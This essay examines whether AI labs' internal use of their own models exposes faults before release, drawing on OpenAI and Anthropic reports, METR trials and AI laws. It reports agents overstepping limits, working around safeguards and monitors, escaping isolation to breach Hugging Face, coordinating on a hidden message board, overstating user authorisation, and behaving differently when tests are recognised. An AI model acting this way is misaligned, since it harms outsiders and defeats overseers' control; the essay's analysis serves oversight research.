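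Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. The newer Opus 4.7 model found it when engineers supplied all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic separately examined the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website and found that automated review would have caught about a third of those bugs. The reviewer had no information about customers' complaints, but Anthropic's engineers already knew that each code change it reviewed contained a bug, which they would not know about a new change.

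### An OpenAI model that would not give up

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal deployment exposed faults that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics.

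In one case, the model was trying to improve its result on a public benchmark for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, where staff would see them, but the benchmark's rules asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its work.

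OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it and used the method, and six later record entries cite it. OpenAI could not undo this the way a firm can withdraw a faulty build from its staff before customers get it.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem, and it tried to obtain them. An automated safeguard blocked the first attempt. The model then worked around the safeguard and told the user it was doing so. Anyone who read that message could easily see what the model was doing, but a person who had left an agent to work for a day might not read it until the agent had finished.

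These cases are weaker evidence for dogfooding than OpenAI suggests. The GitHub post happened during an internal evaluation, and the attempt to get private solutions seems to have happened during one too, so perhaps nobody was relying on either result for their own work. OpenAI does not say whether an employee or a monitoring system noticed the problems first. These cases differed from OpenAI's earlier evaluations because the model had a long time, real tools and a connection to something outside the task.

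The earlier evaluations were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the safeguards judged one action at a time. A simple calculation shows why length matters. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1 per cent in a task of 10 steps, and

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent in a task of 1,000 steps.

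An evaluation made of 10-step tasks would usually show no failures. The formula understates the problem, because a model's steps are not independent when it keeps trying after each refusal. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, which short tasks would not reveal either.

### The pause, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if the model seems to be evading a limit, and prompts the user to decide whether to continue.

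OpenAI then reran a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no numbers. The improvement is encouraging, but engineers had designed the safeguards with such incidents in mind, so success on the same tasks is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

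The missed actions look more like ordinary work mishaps. The model once started a second agent with wider permissions than it needed. Another time, it found that a computer it had been using was gone, began exploring others that belonged to the same employee, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to colleagues. In a third case, when its commands kept freezing, it issued one that would have stopped every program it could stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI's low severity rating therefore partly reflects luck, and a firm that wants to learn from such a case should also rate what would have happened if the command had worked.

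OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It responded more firmly here than it had to its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Pausing an internal tool was also an easier decision, because it disappoints some researchers without taking anything away from customers.

The quiet weeks covered only staff use of that model. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, it shut down the service it used to train models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI says it restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks.

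Another restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI confined Astra, a newer model, to more secure research environments. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and most of the difference went to other models. Labs have to test for such a capability deliberately. Ordinary internal use is a poor way to discover it, because a researcher who asks an agent to fix a training program has no reason to ask it to attack anything.

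### Why the published cases give no rates

Staff and monitors at the two labs found agents that needed correction during long tasks, ignored limits on what they could do, or used a tool recklessly. They were much worse at noticing that an agent had become slightly less capable. A person or a monitor can see from the log of a single session that an agent overstepped its instructions, but finding a small decline requires comparing thousands of sessions.

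It is harder to know how often these faults occur. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A lab may publish one incident because it has fixed the cause and leave out another because it is embarrassing or still unsolved. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

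Calculating a rate also requires counting all the sessions in which the fault could have happened. OpenAI describes individual cases without saying how many sessions its staff ran. Anthropic has published more. Mint reports that a monitor checked every agent action on its platform before it took effect, analysed over 1 billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, and the figure excludes any harmful decisions that the monitor allowed. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of them.

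Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators could estimate the rate of faults by counting them in a random sample of sessions, including ones that neither system had flagged.

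## Whether the lessons of dogfooding hold for AI used inside labs

After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a lab has to combine them with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. The same reasoning supports a hopeful argument about AI labs in general. Labs depend on their own models for much of their programming and research, and their many employees know more about such models than almost anyone else. A faulty model wastes these employees' time, and one that runs out of control on the company's network could do far more harm, so the lab has strong reasons to find and fix faults. By the time customers get the model, its makers should have found and removed its dangerous behaviour.

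There is some evidence that the lessons of dogfooding hold for AI used inside labs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved". Anthropic added that reckless and deceptive behaviour did "not appear to be completely absent". In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had caught rare cases of a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

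The argument depends on five premises: staff use the model as later users will, they recognise its faults, any harm stays inside the company during the trial, the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and the company acts on what it learns.

### Staff and later users

For programming, a lab's staff are a good guide to later users. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code for much the same work as its customers do, though the engineers don't have to pay for it.

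Employees' conversations with a model are a poor guide to how it will respond to a lonely 13-year-old, someone in a mental health crisis or someone planning a crime. Labs don't employ 13-year-olds, so adding more staff testers wouldn't expose a fault that only children trigger. Employees in distress may not want to discuss it with a chatbot that their colleagues monitor.

Lab staff may not use the same version of a model as the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that labs often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Someone who works with such a version learns nothing from it about whether the public version refuses the requests it should.

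Labs don't have to rely on dogfooding to protect these users. They pay people to attack their models, and OpenAI now simulates users in distress. These are good measures, but they leave the safety of these users to tests, which cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

### How well developers judge their own tools

The best reason to trust staff to recognise faults is their experience. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update even though the company's figures looked good. But experienced people can be badly wrong about a tool they use every day.

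*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers chose 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models from early 2025.

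| | Effect of AI on the time a task took | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 per cent.

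The slowdown estimate is now out of date, and it was always imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. In the raw results, which METR (2026) published in February, AI cut the time by 18 per cent for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

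METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson from the trial of programmers than the slowdown. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was not representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

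The trial tested how well programmers judge their speed, not whether they notice defects. A programmer who misjudges an agent's effect on speed by 39 percentage points can still see that it has deleted a file. The trial gives more reason to doubt that programmers would notice faults that build up slowly, such as an agent checking its work a little less carefully than the last version did. Programmers who wrongly believe an agent is saving them a fifth of their time may also be more willing to forgive its mistakes.

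A company can run a randomised trial instead of relying on impressions, though. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 of Google's own engineers, in which the company's internal AI features cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. A lab could test a new model in the same way by giving it to a random half of its staff and comparing how often each half had to correct the agent. The other half would keep the previous model, so the lab could avoid METR's trouble finding people who would work without AI.

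### Harm to people outside the company

When an unfinished mail server crashed at Microsoft, the company's own employees lost their mail, so the company that took the risk also bore the harm. An agent with network access can harm outsiders instead. While OpenAI was trying out its long-running model internally, for example, the model published work on a public website, and other people copied the work before the company could take it down.

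In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described this from the start as a security incident during model evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they found a way out. This was not a failure of dogfooding, because no employee was using the agents for work.

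The incident is still relevant to staff use because it shows that a lab's barriers can fail. One of its causes could also arise in an office, where an employee can easily give an agent an impossible task without knowing it. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

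In other respects, ordinary work is safer than that test, since few employees ask an agent to break into anything. But agents at work may need less ingenuity to do damage because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a lab may let its internal models read private code, start training runs and direct other models.

A lab can fairly argue that a trial with 2,000 employees exposes far fewer outsiders than a release to millions of customers, and is easier to stop. This is a good reason to let staff use a model before customers do, but it doesn't make the staff trial safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. Employees can decide whether finding a fault is worth a day without email, but Hugging Face was not asked whether it would accept the risks of a lab's internal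 testing.

### Models that can tell a test from real work

A faulty spreadsheet gives the same wrong total whether or not anyone is checking it, but a language model may behave differently under test, because the wording can reveal that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled almost all the traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

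Some of those evaluations used well-known sets of programming problems, which are easy to recognise, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. But the difference could hide a fault. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of sessions, but only when it takes them for real use. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, then 10,000 tests would reveal

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 violation.

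If it mistakes 5 per cent of real sessions for tests, 10,000 real sessions would reveal

10,000 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 95 violations.

Internal use therefore has an advantage with AI that it never had with Windows or Exchange. Real work contains none of the artificial details that can reveal a test. But an agent on a lab's network may see the names of internal tools or instructions about monitoring, and could treat its makers' sessions differently from customers' sessions. Its good behaviour with staff would then be weak evidence of how it treats customers.

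### What 100,000 clean sessions prove

Suppose employees have used a model for 100,000 sessions and it has done nothing dangerous. Statisticians can quickly estimate how much reassurance this gives by using the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation to the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its probability.

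If the model fails with probability *p* in each session, the chance of *n* sessions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 100,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. The model could then fail up to 30,000 times in a billion public sessions.

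The rule became popular in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons that a complication can still happen even after a series of operations without one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule is pessimistic, and becomes more so when people combine several such figures. The objection is right if somebody treats the bound as a forecast, since the true number of failures in a billion sessions could be 30, or none. But a lab that wants to know whether it has ruled out a disaster needs the upper bound.

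The calculation assumes that somebody would notice every failure and that the sessions are independent. The table shows how much weaker the result becomes without either assumption.

| What 100,000 clean sessions consist of | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions in which someone would notice any failure | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
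| Independent sessions in which someone would notice one failure in ten | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 50 sessions from each of 2,000 employees, where an employee's sessions either all fail or all succeed | 1 in 670 | 1.5 million |

The last row is an extreme case, but one employee who gives an agent the same kind of task every day still provides less information than 50 people with different tasks.

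The bound also applies only to sessions like those of the staff. Suppose that 1 per cent of public sessions involve people in severe distress, that no employee's session does, and that the model responds dangerously in one such session in 100. In a billion sessions, there would be

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100,000

dangerous responses, over three times as many as the bound of 30,000 allows, although the staff's record was perfect. Windows 7's testers left the same kind of gap where they had no machines like some of the buyers'.

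### Whether the company acts

Labs have sometimes given up time and computing power because of what they learned internally. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model. After the Hugging Face incident, it also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Delaying training tends to delay products, so these decisions probably had a commercial cost.

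However, OpenAI had also released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and it was slow to understand the first signs of trouble before the Hugging Face incident. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation into related activity, but the leaders who could have stopped the tests did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the company resumed the tests.

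METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later examined the incident independently. They could not determine what went wrong in May because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A lab that depends on its model has a reason to keep using it, as well as the reason to fix it that the hopeful argument relies on. A lab whose model writes most of its code would lose a lot by switching it off, and Kwon and Casper argue that whoever first gets a powerful internal model gains a compounding advantage in research. Staff will therefore push hardest to fix faults that slow them down. They may be much more tolerant of an agent that finishes its work quickly but occasionally exceeds its permissions, which is the more dangerous fault.

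A company can reduce this temptation by deciding in advance what would make it stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaign group's assessment of AI companies, urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it had weakened. It also asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

### Checks before staff get a model

If internal use can harm outsiders, a lab needs some assurance before that use begins. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose that labs run two kinds of evaluation before anyone uses a new model internally. One tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its makers don't share. The other, a control evaluation, tests whether the lab's safeguards would hold if the model tried to evade them. If the results were bad, the lab would have to add protections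 before using the model. Most leading labs already had policies of this kind for public releases, and Stix and colleagues want those policies to cover internal use too.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting more staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, and that long tasks with network access had been hard to test. A day was evidently too short to find behaviour that emerged over weeks of work. The review might still have caught cruder problems, so the result is a reason to keep it and to continue monitoring afterwards.

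OpenAI has tried to get some of the benefits of real use before releasing a model by replaying recorded conversations. Its software removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that existing evaluations generally cover too little and don't represent real use, and that replaying real conversations should help with both problems. OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

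OpenAI also took 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used agents based on GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, so the agent could not damage anything real. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Dogfooding the old model thus gave OpenAI a test of the new one that it could run before any employee was at risk.

The method cannot replace real use. Employees will probably give a more capable model harder tasks than the ones they gave the old model. OpenAI also says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, the chance of seeing it in a run of one million is only

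1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent.

The main objection to all these checks is that they delay staff's access to new models. If a lab gives its staff a new version every week and checks each one for 24 hours, staff lose a seventh of their time with it. If the lab changes its model daily, they are always a day behind. Kwon and Casper add that internal models can change continuously through further training and new tools, so an assessment from January may not describe the model that staff use in March. A lab could limit the delay by saving its longest checks for changes that give a model more access or let it work alone for longer. It would then need to watch for small changes that add up to a large one.

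Outside supervision has other drawbacks. Companies would have to share trade secrets, broad rules could burden harmless research, and regulators would need experts who could understand what they saw. Kwon and Casper acknowledge these drawbacks but point out that nuclear and drug regulators already inspect confidential work before the public is exposed to it. And a lab has to meet many of the same safety requirements anyway when it releases the model.

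### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must review those assessments before they use a new model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word, so they have a good deal of freedom to decide when the review is due. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the assessments every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

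New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has very similar rules and gives companies 72 hours to report most incidents. The European Union's AI Act probably covers a model that a company uses internally, because it applies to systems put into service for a company's "own use". But it requires the most detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market.

Neither American law gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries. Customers complain about a faulty public model, but the only people who know about a faulty internal one may be those who work with it. California protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report them to the authorities, while the New York law that Kwon and Casper examined had no such protection.
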